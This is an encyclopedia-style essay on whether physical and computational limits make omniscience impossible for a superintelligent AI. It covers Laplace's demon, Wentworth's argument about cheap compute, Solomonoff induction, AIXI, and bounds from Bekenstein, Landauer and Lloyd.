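# Whether limits on computation and information make a superintelligent system's omniscience impossible

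## What omniscience means here, and how the dispute began

In philosophy and theology, omniscience is complete knowledge. Writers on artificial intelligence usually use the word more narrowly, to mean a complete model of the physical world that can answer any question about it. Some hold that software gets closer to such a model as computing power and data get cheaper. Others hold that physics, cost or missing information prevents even a superintelligence from attaining one. A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds humans, including large groups of experts, at nearly all cognitive tasks. The disagreement matters because much of what people hope or fear from such a system depends on how well it could predict the world it acts in.

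### Laplace's intellect

The idea of a mind that could calculate the whole world is older than computers. Its best-known form comes from the French mathematician and astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902), he imagined an intelligence that knows, at one instant, all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it, and is vast enough to analyse these data. One formula would then cover the motions of the largest bodies and of the lightest atom, and to this intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", in the past or in the future. Later writers called this intelligence Laplace's demon.

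Laplace's confidence came from astronomy. Alexis Clairaut had calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb Halley's comet and predicted its return for the spring of 1759, and the comet came. Laplace thought everything was just as regular. A molecule of air follows its path as strictly as a planet does, he wrote, and "the only difference between them is that which comes from our ignorance". But air is much harder to track. Clairaut had a handful of bodies to follow, while a room of fifty cubic metres holds about 10²⁷ molecules of air, each colliding with others several billion times a second.

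Laplace thought the human mind would always stay "infinitely removed" from the intelligence, which is why people need probability, the actual subject of his essay. *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026), a blog post on the physics of prediction, calls the demon a straw man and suggests that Stephen Hawking's *A Brief History of Time* may have spread the belief that perfect prediction was Laplace's point.

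The intelligence needs three things: the complete present state of the world, the laws by which one state turns into the next, and enough computing power to apply the laws to the state. It could lack any one of these and still have the other two. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (2014), call them observational, dynamical and computational omniscience. They also give the demon two imaginary apprentices, who both have unlimited computing power but noisy observations. The Senior Apprentice has the exact laws, while the Freshman has laws that are very slightly wrong.

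Their test case is a pond of fast-breeding fish. Let *r* be this week's population as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. The Freshman's rule for next week's population is 4*r*(1 − *r*). The true rule, which the Senior has, differs by a small extra term, so the Freshman's forecast for one week ahead is never off by more than 0.005. The pond is chaotic, which means that small errors about the starting state grow exponentially with time, so neither apprentice can trust a forecast made from a single starting value. Frigg and colleagues therefore took 1,024 starting values compatible with the observations and ran them all forward under each rule. The two sets of forecasts overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks, but had almost nothing in common by the eighth. The Freshman gave high odds to populations that did not occur and very low odds to the one that did. The Senior's missing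 data left her uncertain, but her probabilities were still good enough to bet on. The Freshman's were worse than useless, and faster computing would not have improved them.

A machine can also lack the computing power to predict in time. Even if it had the exact state of the air in the room and the exact laws, it would have to work through more than 10³⁶ collisions for each second it simulated. If that took longer than a second, its forecasts would arrive after the event. A cleverer method might skip most of the steps, but for some processes there may be no faster way to predict the outcome than to run every step. Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility. *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* extends the notion from computation to laws and data, and asks whether a proof that any of the three is irreducible would yield an impossibility theorem for demon-like intelligences.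 Its answer is "I don't know".

Laplace was describing determinism, the doctrine that the present state fixes the future, which doesn't settle whether anyone inside the world could predict that future. In the Stanford Encyclopedia entry *Causal Determinism*, Carl Hoefer holds that for humans and other finite agents, determinism and predictability have no logical connection. A fully deterministic system can be unpredictable to every finite agent, and parts of a world that is not deterministic can be highly predictable. A real superintelligence would be a finite agent, because it would have to take its own measurements, store them in ordinary matter, and do its calculations in the same universe as whatever it was predicting.

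### Four grades of knowledge

People who disagree about whether a machine could be omniscient may mean different things by "omniscient", and an argument can rule out one kind of omniscience without ruling out another.

In the most demanding sense, an omniscient being knows every true proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience* gives this as the usual definition. For the room, this covers the position of each molecule, the temperature, and whether someone will open the window (if there is already a truth about that, which some philosophers deny). It also covers all of mathematics and much else unrelated to the room.

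Such knowledge may be impossible even in principle. The philosopher Patrick Grim argued in 1988 that there is no set of all truths. If there were one, then for any chosen truth, each subset of the set would give rise to a further truth, namely that the chosen truth belongs to that subset or that it does not. So there would be at least as many truths as subsets. But Georg Cantor proved that every set has more subsets than members, so the supposed set of all truths would leave some truths out. Alvin Plantinga replied that a being can know all truths without their forming a set. A parallel argument shows that there is no set of all propositions either, yet it makes sense to say that every proposition is true or false. The dispute about AI does not depend on settling this question, because the claim at issue concerns only the physical world.

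Laplace's intellect has the full microstate of the world and an answer to any query about it, which is less than every truth. A microstate is the exact condition of every particle in a system at one moment. For air, if molecules are treated as simple points, it consists of each molecule's position, speed and direction of motion. A record of the microstate contains no entry for "the window opens at ten past three". The system would have to derive that from the particles, including those in the brain of the person sitting by the window. Theologians have argued over whether divine knowledge works like this. Thomas Aquinas held that God sees everything at once and deduces nothing, while George Mavrodes conjectured that all of God's knowledge is inferential. Software of the kind at issue would have to infer its answers, as God does in Mavrodes's conjecture, so even a perfect record would not be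 enough, because each query would require its own computation.

Near-omniscience relaxes this in one respect. A near-omniscient system has a microscopically detailed model of the world, and its predictions fail only because of quantum randomness. If some events in nature really are random, nobody can be certain about them, and the best possible forecast is a correct set of probabilities. Frigg and colleagues remark that in a random universe even the demon could give only probabilities, though they would be perfect. In the room, a near-omniscient system would track the molecules as precisely as quantum physics allows and give exactly the right odds on the window. The exception for quantum randomness can have large effects, because in a chaotic system a disturbance the size of an atom can grow until it is large enough to see.

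The last grade of omniscience is having reliable answers to the questions people care about. These are not about the position of a particular molecule, but about how warm the room will be at six o'clock, whether it will be too stuffy for a meeting, or whether someone will open the window. This grade is not just a weaker version of the others that any sufficiently well-informed system meets automatically. A thermometer and some elementary physics can predict the temperature fairly well. But whether the window will be opened depends on a person, and it might stay uncertain even for a system that knew vastly more about the air than any human ever will.

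### Bits, operations, costs and limits

In AI, "compute" means processing and memory together. Memory is measured in bits. One bit can record the answer to a yes-or-no question, two bits can distinguish four possibilities, and nine bits can distinguish 512, enough to record a room's temperature to a tenth of a degree between 0 and 50 °C. Processing is measured in operations, which are elementary steps such as comparing two bits. The physicist Seth Lloyd (2002) calculates how many operations all the matter in the universe can have performed, and on how many bits.

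A fine-grained model represents a system at or near the level of its microstate. For the air in a room, it needs six numbers per molecule, three for position and three for velocity. At 32 bits per number, describing a single instant takes about 2 × 10²⁹ bits. Even then the numbers are rounded, because in classical physics an exact position has infinitely many digits. A coarse-grained model keeps only a few summary variables, such as the nine-bit temperature, which is detailed enough for setting a thermostat.

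Coarse-graining works as long as the dropped detail stays unimportant. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), discuss a harder case, the single nerve cell. A modeller would like to describe it with a few variables and ignore its proteins. If the cell itself behaves chaotically, there may be no small set of variables that is good enough, and the modeller then has to include the proteins or even finer detail. So whether a coarse-grained model of the person by the window could ever be adequate depends partly on how brains work.

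The argument over money depends on the difference between marginal and total cost. Marginal cost is the cost of one more unit of compute or data, given how much the world already produces. Total cost is the cost of all the units a task needs. If a trillion bits of memory cost one dollar, however many anyone buys, memory for one snapshot of the room would cost 2 × 10¹⁷ dollars, more than a thousand years of the world's present economic output. If the price then fell a millionfold, the next trillion bits would cost a ten-thousandth of a cent, which most people would call free, but the snapshot would still cost 200 billion dollars.

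A limit is the value that a quantity gets arbitrarily close to as another quantity grows or shrinks without end, even if it never reaches that value. If the price of a bit halved every two years forever, it would fall to about a thousandth of its starting level after twenty years and a millionth after forty. It would never reach zero, but its limit would be zero. A statement about what happens "in the limit" therefore describes where a trend is heading, but not how far it will get. It also assumes that the trend can continue. If the energy and matter that computing requires set a price floor, a lowest price that a unit of compute can reach, then the limit of the price is above zero.

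### The 2020 post and the four views

The dispute in its present form began on LessWrong, an online forum for discussing reasoning and AI, with John Wentworth's post *Alignment as Translation* (2020). The post mainly asked what would remain difficult about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, if compute and information cost almost nothing. It spent a couple of paragraphs on the premise that software would then be close to omniscient, and a reader objected to that premise in the comments. Three years later Heninger and Johnson approached the question differently, starting from Laplace, and their post also drew objections.

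These exchanges produced four views. Wentworth holds that software approaches omniscience, apart from quantum noise, as the prices of compute and information fall towards zero. The reader holds that a finite computer cannot contain a fine-grained model of the universe, and that very large computers would stay very expensive even if the marginal cost of computing were close to zero. Heninger and Johnson hold that the needed information cannot be obtained, because no measurement is perfectly precise and chaos magnifies the errors. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* holds that an AI could far surpass humans without being omniscient.

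That commenter's complaint was partly about headroom, the gap between human performance on a task and the best possible performance. Heninger and Johnson explain that headroom can be small either because a task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or because it is so hard that no intelligence could do it well. They were looking for tasks of the hard kind, so they used an unusually strong definition of "superintelligence" as a system with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrarily much compute and memory, constrained only by the laws of physics. Any limit on such a system also applies to every weaker one, though the limit may still be far above the best that humans can do.

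## The case that software approaches omniscience as compute and data become cheap

Wentworth's argument starts from economics. Wentworth calls a constraint on an activity taut if loosening it would let people do more, and slack if loosening it further would change little. New technology can turn a taut constraint slack, and another constraint then becomes the bottleneck. A companion post, *Constraints and slackness as a worldview generator*, turns this into a method of picking a constraint, imagining it tightening or loosening, and asking which technologies people would adopt and which other constraints would shift. If capital became scarcer, for example, more people would do work that machines could do.

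Wentworth applies this to compute and information, which both keep getting cheaper, and asks what would happen if their prices fell to zero. If information cost nothing, software could have a perfect model of the real world, down to microscopic detail. If compute cost nothing, it would also have enough memory and processing power to run any query on that model. The software would then be nearly omniscient, with only quantum noise limiting its predictions. Wentworth does not expect either price to reach zero, but does expect software to get closer to this state as they fall.

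None of this requires artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. A weather program can use a finer grid or more weather stations without general intelligence. Wentworth expects that AGI would come closer to omniscience with the same compute and information, because it could infer more about things that no sensor measures directly and could answer larger queries. He leaves open how much closer it would come. He claims only that it would be no worse "in a big-O sense", meaning that its resource needs would not grow faster than ordinary software's as the problems got larger.

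The premise about information is harder to interpret than the one about compute. People can buy thermometers, cameras and disk space, but nobody sells the position of a particular air molecule, so it has no price that could fall. Wentworth must therefore also assume that cheaper instruments would eventually measure such things, or that software could infer them from what the instruments measure.

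### What the argument is for

Wentworth argues that even if limits on prediction disappeared, people would still have to specify what they want in order to get it. A model that represents the world as molecules could predict the pressure waves in the air when someone says "cat", but nothing in it would connect those waves with the organs and cells of a cat. A person who wanted the cat kept safe would have to specify the cat in terms of molecules. Wentworth regards this translation as the central problem of alignment, though some of his readers expect software to use models at several levels of detail, as people do.

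A few months later, Wentworth set out the general method in *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (2020). He proposes to assume that compute, data and predictive power are plentiful, and to look for the parts of alignment that stay hard. Similarly, someone planning a drive from New York to Los Angeles can ignore petrol stations, because they are everywhere, but might have to plan an electric car's route around charging stations.

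In what Wentworth calls problem relaxation, a designer removes a constraint, solves the easier problem, and uses the solution to work on the original one. Any solution that works with limited compute also works with unlimited compute, so removing the limit can't make the problem harder. If nobody can solve a problem even with unlimited compute and data, it is probably hard. A commenter, John Maxwell, objected that some failures might appear only in the unlimited case, and that it was unclear how much to worry about them when nobody expected to use algorithms that need unlimited compute. Wentworth agreed that trouble with one such algorithm does not make a problem hard. A designer with unlimited compute can use perfect prediction but doesn't have to, so if the trouble goes away when the designer drops that algorithm, the problem was easy.

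*MIRI's Approach*, a blog post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines a computer the size of Jupiter with the single goal of filling the universe with as much diamond as possible. The computer could use brute force to find programs that reproduce everything its sensors had recorded, then use those programs to predict what the sensors would record next. But the programs would be opaque, so even with that much computing power, the computer would have no way to find the carbon atoms represented in them and count the diamonds.

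The existence of a solution that needs unlimited compute also doesn't imply that anyone will run it. The essay *Unbounded analysis* uses computer chess as its main example. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an algorithm for perfect chess, which searches every legal continuation to the end of the game. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 47 years later without searching every continuation. Shannon's algorithm had clarified what kind of work a chess program has to do, but it gave no reason to think that a computer would ever play perfectly.

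In his later post, Wentworth says he does not expect anyone to use the idealised algorithms, but in the earlier one he also claims that technology is heading towards omniscience. The method could survive if that claim were false, since a problem that remains when prediction is effortless is hard whether or not prediction ever becomes so. His conclusion about bottlenecks depends more on the claim, because if prediction stayed difficult, stating what we want might be only one bottleneck among several.

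*Unbounded analysis* also describes how the method can go wrong by simplifying away the thing that was puzzling. Suppose the puzzle is how an AI could justifiably trust a successor it has designed. If we assume the AI can simulate the successor exactly, it must be larger than the successor, which excludes the interesting case of a successor at least as capable as the AI. Assuming free information does little harm for questions about how to state a goal, but it assumes most of the answer when the question is whether a system could know nearly everything.

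### Solomonoff induction

Wentworth is confident that prediction is the easy part because, he writes, with unlimited compute and data we "basically know how" to get the best possible predictions from a given data set, by approximating Solomonoff induction. Ray Solomonoff proposed this mathematical method in 1964. It treats any set of observations as a string of bits and gives a probability for the next bit.

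Every program that prints bits counts as a hypothesis about where the string came from. A program of length *n* bits starts with the weight 2⁻ⁿ, which is the chance that *n* tosses of a fair coin would happen to spell it out. Short programs therefore start with much more weight than long ones, a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. For an observed string *x*, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, write the total weight as

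*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−|*p*|), summed over the programs *p* whose output begins with *x*,

where |*p*| is the length of the program. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then *M*(*x*1) / *M*(*x*), the share of the surviving weight that belongs to programs whose next bit is 1. An equivalent version also allows hypotheses that give only probabilities. After each bit, the method multiplies a hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that bit.

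Suppose a sensor records 0 for every hour a window is shut and 1 for every hour it is open. Suppose also that there are only three hypotheses, with lengths invented for this example. After four hours the record is 0000.

| Hypothesis | Length | Weight at the start | Weight after 0000 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The window stays shut | 3 bits | 32/256 | 32/256 | 78% |
| It opens after four hours and stays open | 5 bits | 8/256 | 8/256 | 20% |
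| Each hour is a fair coin toss | 4 bits | 16/256 | 1/256 | 2% |

The record had a probability of only 1/16 under the coin-toss hypothesis, so that hypothesis has lost most of its weight. The other two fitted the record perfectly and have kept all of theirs. The probability that the window is open in the fifth hour is (8 + ½)/41, or about 21%. If it opens, the weight of "stays shut" drops to zero, "opens after four hours" has 94% of the remaining weight, and the probability that the window is still open an hour later is 97%.

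The 21% depends on which program is shorter, and that depends on the programming language. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, compares a program that prints zeros forever with one that prints ten zeros and then ones. The first is shorter in Python, but one could design a language in which it is longer. If "stays shut" took five bits and "opens after four hours" took three, the probability of an open window after the same four zeros would be 79%. Solomonoff's defenders answer that predictions based on different languages almost always converge as data accumulate. In the example, one more hour of data is enough to decide between the two programs.

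The method's great strength is a guarantee about its total error. The loss on each prediction is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the method gave to what happened, so a probability of one half means a loss of one bit, a quarter means two, and certainty in the right answer means zero. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) shows that the total loss of such a weighted mixture exceeds that of any hypothesis in it by at most minus the logarithm of that hypothesis's starting weight. If a hypothesis n bits long starts with weight 2⁻ⁿ, the excess is at most n bits. The bound holds because the mixture is a sum that includes the hypothesis's own probability times its weight, so it can't be smaller than that product.

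If the world is deterministic, the program that generates the data has no loss, so the mixture's total loss is at most that program's length. Each time the mixture gives the bit that occurs a probability of one half or less, its loss grows by at least one bit. If a 1,000-bit program generates the data, this can therefore happen at most 1,000 times, however long the record gets. This is very strong theoretical support for the idea that enough compute and data lead to near-perfect prediction.

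### AIXI, and why nobody can run either

Solomonoff induction only predicts observations. In 2000 Marcus Hutter combined it with decision-making in an ideal agent called AIXI. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take in the agent's actions and return observations and rewards. It gives simpler programs more weight and updates the weights on everything it has observed. It then considers its possible sequences of actions and the observations that might follow, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

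No computer can carry out either procedure exactly. To find *M*(*x*), a computer would have to discover which programs eventually print *x*, but some run for ever without printing anything more, and no general method can identify them all. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a different argument in 1963, which Sterkenburg simplifies. For any predictor that a computer can run, a second program can run that predictor at each step and print a bit to which it assigns a probability of at most one half. The second program's output follows a definite rule, but the predictor never does better on it than a coin toss. So no program can learn every pattern that a program can produce.

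A computer can still approximate *M*(*x*) from below. It runs the first program for one step, then the first two programs for two steps, then the first three for three, and so on. Whenever a program prints *x*, the computer adds that program's weight to a running total. The total only goes up, and it eventually gets as close to *M*(*x*) as anyone likes. But nobody can tell how close it is at a given moment, because a short program that hasn't printed *x* yet might still do so.

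Predictions are harder to approximate because they are ratios of two such totals. Suppose the search in the window example had found the programs for "stays shut" and the coin toss, but not yet the one for "opens after four hours". The estimated chance of an open window would be 1.5%. Finding the missing program would raise it to 21%, and in a larger example further discoveries might lower it again. The estimates eventually settle on the right value, but more computing can make them worse in the meantime. Leike and Hutter prove that even this weaker kind of approximation fails in general for AIXI. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and no finite calculation can always establish such a tie. A program can approximate the agent if the agent only has to choose an action within some small margin of the best, and if the value of its future rewards is suitably defined.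 Stopping the program at any time gives an answer, which will be nearly right if the program has run for long enough, but nobody knows how long that is.

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report from June 2026, Genewein, Franklin, Hutter and colleagues put AIXI at the top of a continuum of intelligence. AGI sits at roughly the level of the median human, and superintelligence sits far above it. The scale measures an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones, and by definition no agent scores higher than AIXI. They write that ever more powerful superintelligences could approximate AIXI from below, and that some algorithms are guaranteed to improve with more compute.

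Brute-force search improves extremely slowly, as they acknowledge, because each extra bit of length doubles the number of possible programs. If each program takes the same time to run, a millionfold fall in the price of compute would let a search with a fixed budget consider programs only about twenty bits longer, which is less than three characters of ordinary text. Real systems don't search like this. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large language model to predict internet text can be seen as a limited approximation of the universal method, and that the approximation improves with scale. If so, ordinary commercial progress would already be moving systems along the continuum, much as Wentworth's argument requires.

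Sterkenburg doubts that this description has much content, because any prediction method that a computer can run, even a very poor one, counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction under some choice of programming language and limit on computing time. Putnam's argument also applies at every finite stage, so each approximation misses some computable patterns. Neth adds that different approximations may miss different patterns, and so may never agree, however much data they share. The defence that the choice of language eventually stops mattering therefore works for Solomonoff induction itself but can fail for anything that people could build. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of language may matter in practice, and call their arguments for reaching superintelligence with current methods neither complete nor conclusive.

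### From the best prediction to knowledge of the world

Even the exact ideal would be optimal only for the data it had. After four hours of a shut window, the three-hypothesis predictor gives a 21% chance that it opens, and more computing would not improve that figure. The two leading hypotheses agree on everything the sensor has recorded so far, so only another reading can separate them. Some pairs of hypotheses can't be separated by any reading. Suppose two programs describe the same room and window, but a book outside the sensor's view is red in one and blue in the other. If the colour never affects the sensor, both programs predict every reading equally well, and the ratio of their weights stays at the value set by their lengths. The predictor might then forecast the window perfectly without being able to determine the colour of the book.

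The guarantee about total error also becomes much weaker when the hypothesis is a full physical description. Laplace's program for the air in a room would have to contain the starting state as well as the laws, about 2 × 10²⁹ bits at the precision used earlier. The guarantee would then allow about 2 × 10²⁹ bad predictions, enough to get every reading wrong for more than six trillion years at a billion readings a second. The predictor might do far better than this. It certainly would for a thermometer, because a short coarse-grained model predicts temperature well and the guarantee covers that model too. But the predictor could match that model's accuracy without learning where the molecules are.

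An agent, unlike a passive predictor, can act to gather information. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI explores whenever it expects the information to increase its later reward, and stops once it is certain enough, which can be too early. *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of such agents, states a theorem that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal. In some environments it never learns to perform as well as an agent that knew the environment from the start, although it does learn the true value of the course of action it is following.

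*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) constructs an extreme case in which AIXI's starting weights strongly favour worlds where any departure from a certain routine ends all reward. If the routine yields even a little reward, AIXI sticks to it and may never explore. It might then predict the results of its routine very well while learning nothing about the rest of its environment.

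AIXI also considers only computable environments, and since AIXI itself is not computable, its hypotheses exclude any world that contains another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) widens the set of hypotheses to include such worlds. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) offers a partial remedy for AIXI's failure to explore. It describes an agent that explores deliberately, can be approximated by a computer, and satisfies a weaker form of the optimality that AIXI lacks. This agent would eventually try the corridor, but it would remain as uncertain about anything its sensors could not register there as it is about the colour of the book.

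## The objection that a finite computer cannot hold a fine-grained model of the world

The reader who objected to Wentworth's premise wrote that a finite computer cannot contain a fine-grained representation of the entire universe. A later comment in the same thread argues that this is because representing one atom takes more than one atom. If that is right, the perfect model that *Alignment as Translation* describes would have to be bigger than the world. The comment's claim is about physics, unlike the reader's point about cost. To check it, we need to know how many bits it takes to describe an atom and how many atoms it takes to store a bit.

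### Bits per atom

Recording a system's microstate means specifying which of its possible microstates it is in. If there are *W* equally likely microstates, this takes log₂ *W* bits. Physicists already measure this quantity as entropy, *S* = *k* ln *W*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). Dividing *S* by *k* ln 2 converts it into bits. *Energy, Entropy, Information, and Intelligence* (2012) describes entropy as missing information. Someone who knows only the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas still lacks *S*/(*k* ln 2) bits of information about its molecules.

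*Entropy and perpetual computers* counts the bits needed to locate molecules in a container of volume *V* by dividing it into small cells of volume Δ*V*. Each molecule is in one of *V*/Δ*V* cells, so it takes *N* log₂(*V*/Δ*V*) bits to place *N* molecules. Placing ten molecules takes 30 bits with eight cells and 40 bits with sixteen. Smaller cells require more bits, but the number doesn't grow without end, because in quantum mechanics a particle can't have a sharp position and a sharp momentum at once, and this sets a smallest cell worth counting. Molecules of the same kind are also exactly alike, so swapping two of them does not produce a new microstate.

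The earlier snapshot of the air in the room used 192 bits per molecule, or about 2 × 10²⁹ bits in all. The measured entropy of air is only about 34 bits per molecule, or 4 × 10²⁸ bits for the room. Most of the difference arises because the molecules are interchangeable and don't need labels. Giving each of the 10²⁷ molecules its own label would take about 90 bits per molecule.

The same conversion works for any substance whose entropy chemists have measured. At 25 °C and ordinary pressure, it gives:

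| Substance | Bits per atom |
|---|---|
| Air | 17 |
| Iron | 4.7 |
| Liquid water | 4 |
| Diamond | 0.4 |

Gases take the most information to record because their molecules can be almost anywhere. *Quantitative assessment of increasing complexity* (2016) explains that liquids have less room for random arrangements, and solids less still. Diamond is an extreme case because its bonds are so stiff that most of its possible vibrations are in their lowest state at room temperature, and a record only has to list the exceptions.

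### Atoms per bit

Scientific American's *Magnetic Hard Drives Go Atomic* put commercial drives at about a million atoms per bit. Physicists stored a bit in twelve atoms in a 2012 experiment, and in 2017 a team reported storing one in a single holmium atom, on a sheet of magnesium oxide colder than 5 kelvin. The team had stored only two bits this way, according to Science News' *Single-atom magnets store bits of data*. But Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), saw no physical reason why one bit per atom should be impossible on a large scale.

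A kilogram of ordinary matter has roughly 10²⁵ atoms. At one bit per atom, the memory for a snapshot of the room would therefore weigh about four tonnes, although the air itself weighs only 60 kilograms. At a million atoms per bit, the memory would weigh four million tonnes. So the comment about atoms is correct for air, even with the densest memory anyone has demonstrated.

No law of nature requires a memory to have as many atoms as the thing it describes. Two atoms of memory, storing one bit each, would be enough to describe five atoms of diamond. Nor is one bit per atom a fundamental limit. Lloyd calculates that a kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre could hold about 2 × 10³¹ bits if all its mass became radiation. That is enough for about 500 snapshots of the room, so one kilogram could in principle describe 30 tonnes of air. Nobody knows how to control such a memory, which Lloyd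 compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Physics limits the number of distinguishable states, and the number of atoms is only a rough guide to that limit.

Compression can reduce the storage a model needs when some possibilities are much more likely than others. Claude Shannon showed that the average length of a message cannot be less than its entropy, which is −Σ *p* log₂ *p* for possibilities with probabilities *p*. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024) applies this result to gas clouds in space. Suppose the window is open one hour in sixteen, independently of every other hour. Each hour then has about a third of a bit of entropy, and a year's record shrinks from 8,760 bits to about 3,000. If a fair coin decided each hour whether the window was open, the record would not shrink.

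Air that has settled down is like the coin, because all the microstates compatible with its condition are about equally likely. The 34 bits per molecule remain after the best possible compression. A particular microstate might have a shorter description, but there are too few short descriptions to cover them all. Under any code, fewer than one in 500 strings of bits can be shortened by ten bits or more. A coarse-grained model avoids this limit by discarding information, so it no longer models the microstate.

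### Exact quantum states

The count so far covers only states that a measurement could tell apart. Describing an exact quantum state takes much more information. A particle with two states, such as a magnetic atom that points up or down, can also be in a combination of the two, and describing the combination takes two numbers, one for each state. Two such particles need four numbers, for up-up, up-down, down-up and down-down. Three need eight, and 300 need 2³⁰⁰, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so an ordinary computer that stored one number on every atom could not hold the state of 300 particles.

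This is the worst case. If the particles are independent of each other, 600 numbers are enough, and physicists have good shortcuts for many states in between. A quantum computer would avoid the problem because its memory consists of two-state quantum systems (qubits), and 300 qubits can take on any state of the 300 particles. Lloyd (2002), in *Computational Capacity of the Universe*, notes that a quantum computer can simulate any system with local interactions using the same energy and number of possible states as the system itself.

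When physicists argued that classical computers cannot efficiently simulate certain quantum systems, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar answer. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), he points out that whoever runs the simulation could use quantum computers. That removes the exponential growth in computing resources, but a general simulation would still need a quantum memory as large as the system it simulates. Getting answers out is also harder than with ordinary memory. Measuring 300 qubits yields at most 300 bits and disturbs their state, so another query may need another run.

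### What physics allows a computer to do

**Storage.** Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on the information in any region that is not dominated by its own gravity. A sphere of radius *R* that contains energy *E* can hold at most

*I* = 2π*ER* / (ħ*c* ln 2) bits,

where *c* is the speed of light and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, counting all of its mass as energy, this comes to 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Lloyd's figure of 2 × 10³¹ is far lower because it is an estimate for actual radiation in that volume. Only black holes are known to reach Bekenstein's limit, and making one would be no help here. A black hole of one kilogram would be so small that it could hold only 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, and Lloyd estimates that it would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

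Hans Bremermann proposed in the 1960s that a computer of mass *m* can process at most about *mc*²/*h* bits per second, where *h* is Planck's constant. For one kilogram, that is 1.4 × 10⁵⁰. Critics objected that the derivation misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin later gave the idea a firmer basis by proving that a quantum system with average energy *E* needs at least *h*/(4*E*) seconds to change into a fully distinguishable state. Flipping a bit is such a change, so a computer can perform at most 4*E*/*h* operations per second. For one kilogram, this gives 5.4 × 10⁵⁰, four times Bremermann's figure. Dividing the same energy among more processors does not raise the total, because each one runs more slowly.

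Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Erasure releases heat because the basic laws of physics never turn two different states into one. If a memory cell ends up at 0 whether it held 0 or 1 before, the difference must survive somewhere else, usually in the random motion of molecules.

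Only erasing information requires this energy, though, and a computer can avoid most erasing. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be done in reversible steps, which in principle need not release any heat. Correcting errors does involve erasure, so a real machine would still release some. Lloyd calculates that the one-kilogram computer, running at full speed, would have to make fewer than one error in ten billion operations to avoid overheating. Even then, it would have to get rid of 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off.

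No signal travels faster than light, so a message takes at least 2*R*/*c* to cross a computer of radius *R*. In Lloyd's one-kilogram machine, a bit could flip about ten billion times while a signal crossed the machine. A signal would need at least 0.04 seconds to cross a computer as wide as the Earth, and a molecule of air has some 300 million collisions in that time. This delay would make the model unworkable if every collision depended on data from the far side of the machine, but molecules collide only with their neighbours, which a well-designed model would store close together. The delay matters more for queries that combine information from across the model.

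A less exotic machine keeps its atoms intact and stores one bit on each. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of such a computer could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second, far below the ultimate limit but still enormous. The machine would need a huge number of parallel connections to read its memory, because reading 10²³ bits one after another at 10¹² bits per second would take more than 3,000 years.

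Lloyd's 2002 paper applies the same limits to everything inside our cosmic horizon, the region from which signals could have reached us since the Big Bang. The energy in this region is roughly ρ*c*² × (*ct*)³, where ρ is the average density and *t* is the age of the universe. Dividing by ħ gives the rate of operations, and multiplying by *t* gives a total of about ρ*c*⁵*t*⁴/ħ, or 10¹²⁰ operations. The matter could hold about 10⁹⁰ bits, based on its maximum entropy. Including information in gravity itself might raise this to 10¹²⁰ bits. In *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*, Aaronson gets a similar figure of about 10¹²² qubits from Bekenstein's limit and the accelerating expansion of the universe.

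Lloyd interprets these numbers as both the most computing that all the matter in the universe can have done so far and the least that a quantum computer would have to do to simulate the universe directly. Such a simulation would therefore need a computer with the resources of the whole universe.

### A copy of the Earth

The Earth has about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Suppose that a model needs just one bit for each. This is a low estimate, because iron has almost five bits of entropy per atom at room temperature and the Earth's interior is much hotter. A memory that stored one bit in each of its atoms would need as many atoms as the Earth has. If it used a million atoms per bit, it would need the matter of a million Earths, which is three times the mass of the Sun. In a 1999 study of planet-sized computers, Anders Sandberg estimated that a realistic one the size of Jupiter would hold about 10⁴⁷ bits, a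 thousandth of what the model needs.

Erasing 10⁵⁰ bits once at room temperature would release at least 2.9 × 10²⁹ joules, as much energy as the Sun gives off in about twelve and a half minutes. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a computer powered by that light alone would need about 50,000 years' worth to erase the bits once.

A running model would also have to update its contents. Atoms in a solid vibrate roughly 10¹³ times per second. A computer that modeled the Earth in real time, erasing and rewriting every bit once per vibration, would need the power output of more than 10¹⁵ Suns. Reversible computing could cut this drastically, and so could a colder machine, since each erasure at 3 kelvin takes a hundredth as much energy. Neither would reduce the memory required, so memory is the firmer obstacle to modeling the whole planet.

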